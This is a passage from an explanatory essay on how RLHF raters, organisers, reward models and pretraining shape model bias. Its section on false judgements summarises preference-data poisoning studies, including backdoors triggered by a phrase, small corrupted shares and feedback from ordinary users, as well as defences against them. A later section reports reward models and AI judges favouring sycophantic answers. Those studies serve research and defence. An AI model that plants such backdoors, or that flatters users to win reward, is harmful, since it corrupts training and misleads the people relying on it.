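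Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater would halve the possible gain from lying. But the first part of the loss, which comes from using a median instead of an average, shrinks only with more raters. Adding raters increases the second part unless each rater also makes more comparisons. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

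The guarantees also require that a policy can have any combination of the qualities, within limits. The brevity example violates this condition, since neither answer is both very brief and very warm. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, and a rater who gains by lying is probably exploiting one. The theorems usefully show what is given up for honesty in a simple setting, but they don't establish that the median would protect a commercial chatbot.

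Another option is to pay raters in a way that rewards honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites several such schemes and notes that existing methods for weighting workers' answers largely assume the workers are truthful. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

### False judgements

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has trained models for various AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer to sabotage the training, and otherwise choosing at random. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

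That doubt seems reasonable if the sabotage is spread across every subject. Suppose 80% of honest raters choose the better answer and one rater in 200 always chooses the worse one. The better answer still wins 79.6% of comparisons. Sabotage aimed at a single subject is more dangerous. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 300 false judgements are only 0.3% of the total, but they could be 60% of the judgements about a company that appears in only 500 pairs.

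Early experiments reported effects from similarly small shares. *SAFER* (2025) describes one 2024 study that planted a harmful hidden behaviour in a model by corrupting 0.5% of the preference data, and another that manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the judgements. These were laboratory tests with important limits. *RLHFPoison* (2023) used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and its attack was less effective on the final model because it could act only through the reward model. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attack reached the language model only if, in at least 82.8% of tests, the corrupted reward model picked the planted answer over the one raters had preferred.

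In the most systematic comparison, *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues trained 22 models on data in which they had corrupted 3% or 5% of the pairs. One aim was to make a model mention a particular company or political subject whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. With 3% of pairs corrupted, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to more than 81 in another. Most models behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the change.

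Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the largest. In the Llama-2 family, it was 67 points for the smaller of two models and 12 for the larger. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the corrupted share and the effect, and concluded that even a small amount of corrupted data could change behaviour dramatically. The large differences between models trained on the same data suggest that the share alone is a poor guide to the danger.

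A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that when 10% of the training pairs were corrupted, two models came to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the corrupted pairs. On new prompts, however, the models were much less reliable at producing the kind of answer the attacker wanted. One possible reason is that the researchers trained them with DPO, which doesn't necessarily make the chosen answer likely overall.

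Outsiders may be able to steer a model without working as raters. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a few hundred pieces of feedback that ordinary users could give measurably changed a model, and the changes persisted when the researchers mixed in harmless feedback. Developers also have fewer ways to check feedback from users than from employees. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible for anonymous users.

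*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't require the developer to know which judgements are false. The developer sets an upper limit, $K$, on how many judgements an attacker could have reversed. The method then calculates how much reversing each judgement would distort training, and discards the $K$ judgements with the largest potential effect. A gentler version keeps these judgements but gives them less weight. Under certain assumptions, the trained model stays within a calculable distance of one trained on honest data, whichever $K$ judgements the attacker reversed.

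The defence also discards honest judgements. It removes the pairs whose two answers differ most in the features the model uses, and these may be some of the most informative comparisons. If there was no attack, the developer loses them without any benefit. The proofs cover only a simplified kind of model, and the tests on more realistic models were small and preliminary.

### Honest judgements, chosen assignments

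An organiser can influence the result without anyone giving a false judgement, for instance by choosing which answers to compare. In the vote on nuclear power, suppose the organiser adds two paraphrases of the enthusiastic answer, and all three raters honestly find them slightly worse than the original. The enthusiastic answer gains six points by beating them, while the balanced answer gains four, because Ana prefers the paraphrases to it. The enthusiastic answer now wins by 13 points to 12. Halpern and colleagues note that this can also happen by accident, since language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

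The organiser also decides whose judgements to keep. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. They were trying to remove noise, not to reach a particular result. But because the filter had such a large effect, an organiser who wanted a particular result could use one like it and justify it as noise removal.

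Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested an even less visible kind of influence, in which the organiser controls only who judges what. Everyone answers honestly and does the same amount of work as before, every item gets the same number of judgements, and the training method stays the same. In their example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe and less likely to call political answers unsafe. If Alice is judging politics and Bob health, the organiser can swap their tasks and expect more "unsafe" verdicts on both topics.

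To do this on a larger scale, the organiser uses people's past judgements to predict how each person would rate each new item. A computer then finds the assignment with the highest or lowest predicted total, keeping all the workloads fixed. The organiser needs raters who are strict about some subjects and lenient about others. A rater who is strict about every subject doesn't help, because they do the same amount of work under every assignment.

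The first tests used DICES, a dataset in which many people judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated a shortage of time by using only some of each person's recorded judgements. They then trained a language model to predict whether people would call an answer unsafe. The table compares steered assignments with the average of six assignments that ignored past judgements.

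| Text design | Raters | Items per rater | Change in share flagged unsafe, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| S2 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| BASE | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| LARGER | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The very large effect in S1 is unlikely to be typical. S2 used the same 104 people and a different split of the same dataset, yet its effect was about one-twelfth as large. In LARGER, an earlier comparison with two other unsteered assignments gave a change of −5.5 points, also with an interval that included zero. Models from unsteered assignments in LARGER disagreed on an average of 13% of decisions. Which people judge which items can therefore change a model considerably even when the organiser isn't trying to steer it, and this makes deliberate steering harder to recognise.

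The evidence for steering in both directions comes from a dataset called Road, in which 48 people rated how hazardous short video clips looked. Each person rated 18 of the 288 training clips, and each clip was rated by three people. Steering upwards raised the trained model's average score by 3.6 points out of 100 and the share of clips it flagged as highly hazardous by 12.5 percentage points. Steering downwards lowered the score by 3.5 points and the share by 9.5 percentage points. The intervals for all four changes excluded zero.

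Liu and colleagues then varied what the organiser knew and was allowed to do. Each gap below is the average score of the model steered upwards minus that of the model steered downwards.

| Road condition | Gap in score, points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All 288 past ratings linked to each person | 7.0 |
| 64 past ratings linked to each person | 4.9 |
| 16 past ratings linked to each person | 2.3 |
| Personal differences attached to the wrong clips | −0.2 |
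| Full histories, half the assignments fixed by a public rule | 2.8 |

In the fourth condition, the organiser still knew how far each person tended to depart from the average, but not on which kinds of clip. The effect disappeared, which supports the explanation that steering depends on differences between subjects. In another control, the organiser used a different person's history for each rater. Compared with this control, the correct histories moved scores up by 4.8 points and down by 4.2. The organiser's power therefore comes from detailed records of individual raters, though developers also need such records to check raters' work.

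The public rule is the most promising remedy. It sets half the assignments without looking at anyone's past judgements, and the organiser chooses the rest. The rule cut the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a second type of model, without reducing anyone's participation. The organiser still had some influence, and the researchers tested the rule only on the videos.

Another rule required each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar content. On Road it narrowed the gap to 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 when the groups were not based on similarity. It didn't reliably help with the chatbot conversations, where the gap was wider on some measures. Adjusting both the average and the spread of the models' scores afterwards, using a separate set of judgements, left no clear evidence of steering in the shares of flagged clips on Road. Adjusting only the average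 left some of the effect.

Steering can also reverse a majority in theory. In one of the paper's constructions, 27 people rank three options, with a 15–12 majority on each of the three pairs. If each person judges just one pair, with nine people per pair, a suitable assignment of people to pairs can reverse any or all of those majorities by 6 votes to 3, even though everyone answers honestly and does an equal share of the work.

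### Evidence outside the laboratory

Apart from the contractor's confession, nearly all of this evidence comes from proofs and from simulations in which researchers corrupted public datasets themselves or selected from ratings that people had already given. A sceptic can reasonably object that, as of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a deployed model whose behaviour changed because somebody falsified its ratings or rigged their assignment. But at least one paid rater says in Cox's interview that they have tried sabotage, so the objection now applies only to its effects.

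People have also attacked AI systems without using ratings. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, admitted that an intern had sabotaged the training of some of its models, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes coordinated groups that post false text for AI systems to pick up. These groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A Reddit community devoted to the subject started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers a wider movement with similar aims. These cases suggest that some people would want to manipulate ratings too.

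No case has been documented, but this is less reassuring because outsiders can't see the records. Statistical checks might catch a careless saboteur who submits false judgements. If an organiser instead steers the result by choosing who judges each task, there are no false judgements to find, and the organiser can often give an innocent reason for the choice.

Developers have little reason to steer assignments secretly, because they can usually write the preference they want into the rules. A vendor's scheduler, who can't change the rules, is probably more tempted, as is a company that has promised to learn from a community but would prefer a different answer. Such a company could truthfully publish figures showing that every group took part equally, even while steering assignments. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits also record how the organiser assigned the tasks and what the organiser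 knew about the raters when assigning them.

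## The view that the model and the training method matter more than the raters

A model can end up with a bias that none of its raters had, even if all of them were honest and nobody rigged their assignments. Raters only choose between answers, without recording why, so the reward model can learn to reward something other than what they liked. The reward model also starts out as a language model that already has associations, and the training algorithm determines how much the raters' choices change the final model. On this view, raters are often blamed for biases that came from the model or the training method.

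Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was there before preference training, which fits this view. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee show in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that raters can also reinforce a bias they don't share. When the better answers are also slanted, raters who choose them for their quality reward the slant too.

### Features that reward models overrate

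*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features of answers: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. These features usually occur alongside others.

To separate them, the researchers made counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, for instance by padding it with redundant phrases, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, so that any other changes from rewriting should affect both. They did this for 100 questions per feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Four open reward models, whose developers had all used Skywork,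 a public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of cases, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the reward model tended to score responses higher when they had more of the features that people slightly disliked.

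The 39% figure probably overstates the problem, because even a faithful reward model would often disagree with the majority of three people. Suppose 60% of people prefer the plainer answer in every pair. A faithful reward model scores that answer slightly higher and so always picks it, but a majority of three people picks it only about 65% of the time. They would disagree on about 35% of pairs even if the reward model made no mistakes. The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence of a problem, since a faithful reward model shouldn't favour what most people dislike.

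But the people who judged these pairs were not the raters whose choices had trained the reward models. For four of the five features they were online workers who had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them harder to impress. In the training data, answers with some of the features did win more often. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs where only one answer used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Raters may have picked the jargon-heavy answers because they were more accurate, and the reward model then learned to reward jargon itself. Some of these choices may not have involved a rater at all. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, point out that widely used preference datasets often contain synthetic answers scored by an existing reward model.

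Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer, and still labelled the other answer the winner. Retraining on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary ones, cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often the models and people chose the answer with the added feature fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10. Scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

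Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the retraining, the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so the retraining overcorrected. The method helped where the reward model had exaggerated a bias and did harm where people had the same preference or a stronger one. Before using it, a developer would need to know whether their reward model exaggerates the bias they want to correct.

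The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Values left over from pretraining

A reward model starts with almost everything its underlying language model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

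Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary, so they didn't have to guess in advance which answers might be revealing. In earlier work, they had found two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

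In a broader test, the researchers used 54 versions of the question and psychologists' lists of words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The same difference appeared in the pretrained language models, which no rater had yet influenced.

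The ten reward models differed in many ways besides their starting points, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. On Skywork's roughly 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. On a second dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models that started from Qwen, Alibaba's model, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

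Hardly any preference pair asks a rater to choose between love and freedom. Where raters' choices don't settle a question, the reward model probably relies on its pretraining. The experiment supports the view best for subjects that raters seldom judge, and is weaker evidence about something like flattery, which comes up in thousands of pairs. One-word answers are also very different from normal conversation. However, the effect is unlikely to be limited to small models. When the researchers compared the underlying language models, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters.

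Pretraining can therefore affect the result in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already has leanings, and the reward model meant to correct them may have similar ones.

### Whose opinions score highly

Fulay and colleagues reported political bias in reward models in 2024 but did not establish its source. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined whose opinions seven open reward models match. She had each model score every answer option for 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into shares to compare with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

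The models ranked the groups in similar orders. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 overall, 0.83 for groups defined by political party and 0.91 for income groups. They matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, and matched people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative poorly. Prompting the models for a particular group's view didn't remove these differences.

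Models from several developers could lean the same way because of similar pretraining, but similar raters could equally be the cause. The shared lean may also be partly an artefact of how it was measured. A reward model that gives every option a similar score will look most like a group whose members disagree with each other, which would explain why both political extremes matched the models poorly.

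### The same judgements under different training methods

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' opinions during training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The largest changes came early, in supervised fine-tuning. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral when trained on real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. When trained on synthetic instructions instead, it became 15 points more supportive. Neither dataset was intended to teach an opinion about immigration.

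Training on two standard preference datasets then changed the models' opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal. That seems slightly too strong, because support on climate change rose by 20 points in one run with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. They explain the generally small changes by noting that the winning and losing answers usually differed in style and length but took the same position. People who judged such pairs therefore had almost no chance to pass on their politics.

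The researchers then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against. In one version, the preferred answer was always the supporting one. Trained on this same version with three methods, the Llama model shifted towards supporting immigration by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and none under PPO. Under PPO, the KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

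This is probably the clearest evidence that the method matters, but the DPO result also shows that judgements can change the model a lot when the answers being compared differ in substance. A developer whose answer pairs differ only in style could therefore be wrong to conclude that its raters' politics are harmless, because those politics might affect the model if later pairs cover contested subjects.

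### ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI told its raters not to favour any political group, and xAI told its tutors to watch for "woke ideology". If raters had passed these rules on to the models, ChatGPT should be neutral and Grok should lean right. If pretraining mattered more, the two should lean the same way, since both presumably learned from much of the same internet text.

Early measurements fit the pretraining explanation better. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises earlier studies, which consistently found that ChatGPT leaned left. A December 2023 audit found that Grok did too, and xAI then promised to make it more neutral. Harrison (May 2025) described a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models.

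In the summer of 2025, New York Times reporters ran something close to an experiment by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its system prompt, the instructions that xAI adds before a conversation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it had the May prompt, but named the left under a July prompt that told it to be "politically incorrect". A version for businesses, without these instructions, answered much as ChatGPT and Gemini did.

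So Grok's underlying model still resembled its rivals, although tutors had been working from xAI's document since at least early that year. This weakens the view that written rules decide how a model answers, at least when the rules reach the model only through raters. The tutors may still have had some effect, because Grok might have been further left without them. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update in early July moved the answers well to the left, and that xAI reversed the change within days. New ratings could hardly have caused such a large shift so quickly.

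xAI's system prompts also didn't all push in one direction. Fortune (2025) quotes a July version that warned Grok about biased media and told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. The Grok 4 prompt that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces asked for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tried to force a partisan answer.

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test of its own models using about 500 prompts it had written, covering 100 topics from five political angles. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3, an earlier reasoning model, scored 0.138.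 The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral prompts and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That estimate includes responses on nonpolitical topics, so it gives little information about political conversations. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the responses in the study using standards that OpenAI derived from its own rules. The study is therefore best read as a check on how well the models follow OpenAI's idea of neutrality.

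In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran a larger independent test of models available in July 2026. Scripted users revealed their politics in conversation, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies. Timoneda counted a reply as declining to take a position if it only described both sides.

| | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
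|---|---|---|
| Replies on abortion that took no position | 7% | 85% |
| Average position on abortion, strongly liberal users | 8.40 | 4.05 |
| Average position on abortion, strongly conservative users | 4.82 | 0.07 |
| Average position on climate change, strong sceptics | 9.98 | 6.78 |
| Average position on climate change, users who strongly accept the science | 10.00 | 8.35 |

*On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. On climate change, 10 is the scientific consensus. Averages leave out replies that took no position.*

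When Grok took a position on abortion, the position was conservative, as xAI's rules would suggest. But it took one so rarely that it came closer to OpenAI's 2023 advice against taking positions on controversial topics than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 scored 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves. Its score moved about 1.6 points from there for strong liberals and about 2 for strong conservatives, so it accommodated both sides to a similar degree, and the imbalance was mostly in the score it started from.

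Other recent tests give conflicting results on how different the two chatbots are. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 political propositions before Sweden's 2026 election and found the largest gap between GPT and Grok. On a scale from −2 to +2, Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Supporting both proposals makes little political sense, so the other models' scores may partly reflect agreement with whatever the prompt proposed.

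*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), by contrast, found that Grok 4.3 leaned much the same way as GPT-5.4 mini on climate change and on Russia's war in Ukraine. The wording of the prompts also made a large difference. In neutral settings, Grok's answers were 0.36 points from neutral when the prompts came from templates and 0.05 when a language model had written them. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 0.48 and 0.07.

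The newest comparison is Koch and Posztos's (2026) *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, which compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half the Democrats. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia makes the most conservative politicians' biographies more conservative and the most liberal politicians' biographies more liberal, rather than favouring a party. The published parts of xAI's document for tutors contain no rule requiring this.

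### Why the two chatbots can't settle the matter

OpenAI and xAI differ in their pretraining data, raters, training methods, system prompts and rules, and any of these could explain a difference between ChatGPT's and Grok's answers. Similar answers are no easier to interpret, because opposite influences could have cancelled out.

Comparing a company's models over time has the same problem. Timoneda put the abortion questions to Grok 3 in February 2026. When pressed, it gave strongly liberal users answers averaging 9.2 and moderately conservative users answers averaging 1.9. Five months later, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals. This matches Musk's public statements, but Timoneda points out that nobody outside the company can tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident. If replies without a position are counted as neutral, Grok 3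 averaged 5.10 overall and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, so a test that compared only overall averages would have missed most of the change.

Timoneda reached both versions through xAI's programming interface, where the public chatbot's system prompt normally doesn't apply. Grok 4.3's conservative lean on abortion therefore probably comes at least partly from training, whereas in 2025 the system prompt seemed to account for most of Grok's lean. The change could mean that xAI's tutors eventually had an effect, or that xAI changed the pretraining data, the supervised fine-tuning examples or the algorithm. To isolate the raters' effect, someone would have to train two copies of one pretrained model by the same method, one on OpenAI's ratings and the other on xAI's, and test both without a system prompt.

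## Can bias be found in raters' records and task assignments?

Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment, but the companies can look for bias before training starts. They and their vendors know who judged each pair, what that person chose and usually when. With these records they can compare each rater's judgements with those of other raters, those of experts and the rater's own earlier ones. These comparisons catch careless raters fairly well, but most miss a bias that nearly all raters share.

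### Agreement between raters

The simplest check is to give two raters the same items and count how often their verdicts match. Some matches happen by luck, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

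Suppose Dina and Emil judge whether the same 100 answers are safe.

| | Emil: safe | Emil: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Dina: safe | 82 | 8 |
| Dina: unsafe | 8 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 answers. But each calls 90% of the answers safe, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Of the 18 answers that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only two.

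Raters would usually agree on about 50% of preference pairs by chance, because the better answer is as likely to appear first as second. Agreement on 84% would then give a kappa of 0.68.

*TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, compared judgements on 300 samples. Human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.6 if they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Language models acting as raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Agreement can be much lower on contested subjects, as it was when Ali and colleagues had people rate answers about gender.

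Agreement can be low even among good raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes pairs of answers so ambiguous or dependent on context that trained annotators struggled to say which was better.

Raters can agree closely and still judge badly. Suppose two raters always choose the longer of two pancake recipes, and the longer one appears first in half the pairs. If their choices are recorded as "first" or "second", their kappa is 1. If an analyst instead records them as "longer" or "shorter", both raters chose "longer" every time, so the agreement expected by chance is also 100% and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. Only someone who already suspected that length mattered would notice this.

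Selecting raters for agreement can make a shared bias worse. Suppose 70% of a workforce prefers flattering answers and 30% prefers plain ones. When comparing a flattering answer with a plain one, raters in the majority agree with about 70% of their colleagues, and raters in the minority with about 30%. A developer who dismisses everyone below 50% removes the whole minority. Agreement on these pairs then rises from 58% to 100%, and the share won by the flattering answer rises from 70% to 100%.

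Developers have differed on whether to select raters by agreement. OpenAI chose its 2022 raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, Anthropic's early project favoured prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement. This approach keeps dissenters in the pool, along with people who click quickly without reading.

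### Questions with known answers

A developer can also test raters on items that experts have already judged. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a trial round in which raters judged 100 such samples. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could go on to the real work. China's rating standard requires an exam and spot checks for similar reasons.

Developers can hide further test questions among ordinary tasks. Suppose a rater gets 20 of them, each a choice between two answers, and needs at least 16 right to pass. Someone choosing at random has about a 0.6% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 96% chance. The saboteur in Cox's article would almost certainly fail. A rater who sabotaged only the pairs about one company would pass, unless a test question covered that company.

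Test questions measure whether a rater agrees with the experts who wrote the answer key. If those experts prefer long responses, a rater has to favor them too to score well. Test questions also need one response to be clearly better, but raters' unstated preferences matter most when both responses are acceptable.

A developer can write questions to expose a preference, for example by pairing a flattering answer that contains an error with a plain answer that doesn't. A rater who fails these questions but passes all the others has a measurable weakness for flattery. If the whole workforce fails them, the developer has found a shared bias that no measure of agreement between raters would have revealed, though this works only for biases the developer has thought to test for.

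### Estimating error rates without known answers

Expert answers are expensive. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without them, provided that several raters judge the same items. Their model treats the correct label of each item as unknown. It gives each rater $j$ a fixed probability, $\theta^{(j)}_{k\ell}$, of choosing label $\ell$ when the correct label is $k$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose correct label is $k$, the probability of the labels that $J$ raters gave to one item is

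$$P(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_J) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta^{(j)}_{k\,\ell_j}$$

Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that they make their mistakes independently. The calculation usually starts by treating the majority's verdicts as correct and scoring each rater against them. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

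Suppose Farah picks the better answer 90% of the time, and Gus and Hana each pick it 60% of the time, whether it appears first or second. If Farah chooses the first answer in a pair and the other two choose the second, the odds in favour of Farah's choice are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method would select Farah's choice over the majority's.

It can find these accuracies because they affect how often the raters agree. Farah agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and Gus and Hana agree with each other 52% of the time. Only two sets of accuracies fit the agreement rates of all three pairs. One is the true set, and the other is its mirror image, with Farah right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Analysts normally rule out the second by assuming that raters do better than chance.

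This works badly when raters share a bias, because their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose all three now judge perfectly, except that Gus and Hana like flattery. In 80 of 100 pairs, everyone chooses the better answer. In the other 20, the worse answer flatters the user, and Gus and Hana choose it while Farah doesn't. Gus and Hana always agree, and Farah agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The estimated accuracies are therefore 100% for Gus and Hana and 80% for Farah, when in fact Farah is right 100% of the time and the other two 80%. A developer who trusted these estimates would give less weight to Farah, the only rater not swayed by flattery.

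### Strain that many raters share

Raters' working conditions can also give them a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use "rater state" to mean a person's emotions, attention and self-regulation while judging. They propose that people under prolonged strain may prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This bias could change when the conditions do, unlike one that comes from a rater's background or politics.

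A rater's strain from one job, such as labelling violent content, could carry over into a later job comparing answers. Comparing answers could also be distressing in itself if many of the prompts are about abuse or self-harm.

If raters make a fraction $f$ of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the share choosing a particular kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall share rises by $f\delta$. In one of the paper's illustrations, strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the share among them by 15 percentage points, which turns an even overall split into 53–47. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the model's odds of giving the favoured answer by about 3.3.

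Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and might not make it much easier to detect. When people work in groups of $n$ and their judgements have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, $N$ raters provide only as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters count as about 48. The margin of error on a vote by 48 people is about 14 percentage points either way, far too wide to reveal a shift of 3. The correlation is a guess, though, because nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

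Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation, where people view disturbing material all day. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), however, reproduces an account of a woman who rates and moderates the output of Google's AI products. She said that having to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, had led to anxiety and panic attacks. The account does not show whether this strain affected her ratings.

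A company with the right records could look for the effect directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would expect raters' choices to drift within a session, especially after many distressing prompts, and several raters' choices to change at the same time when a policy changes. Choices that stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and rule changes would count against their hypothesis. The fairest test would probably be to spread pairs randomly across each shift and compare each rater's early and late judgements, so that harder pairs couldn't explain any difference.

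The audit they propose for outsiders tests finished models instead. It gives each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, and collects at least five answers per prompt. Software then measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much it validates before suggesting help. If strained raters influenced the model, these features should be strong on distressing prompts and weak on neutral ones.

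The audit is still a plan as of the paper's September 2026 version. The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, only to check that the measurements work. It couldn't show whether strained raters affected Tülu 3, partly because any unusual warmth might have come from GPT-4o, which wrote some of the model's sample answers and rated the new comparisons used in Tülu 3's preference training.

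### Agreement with oneself

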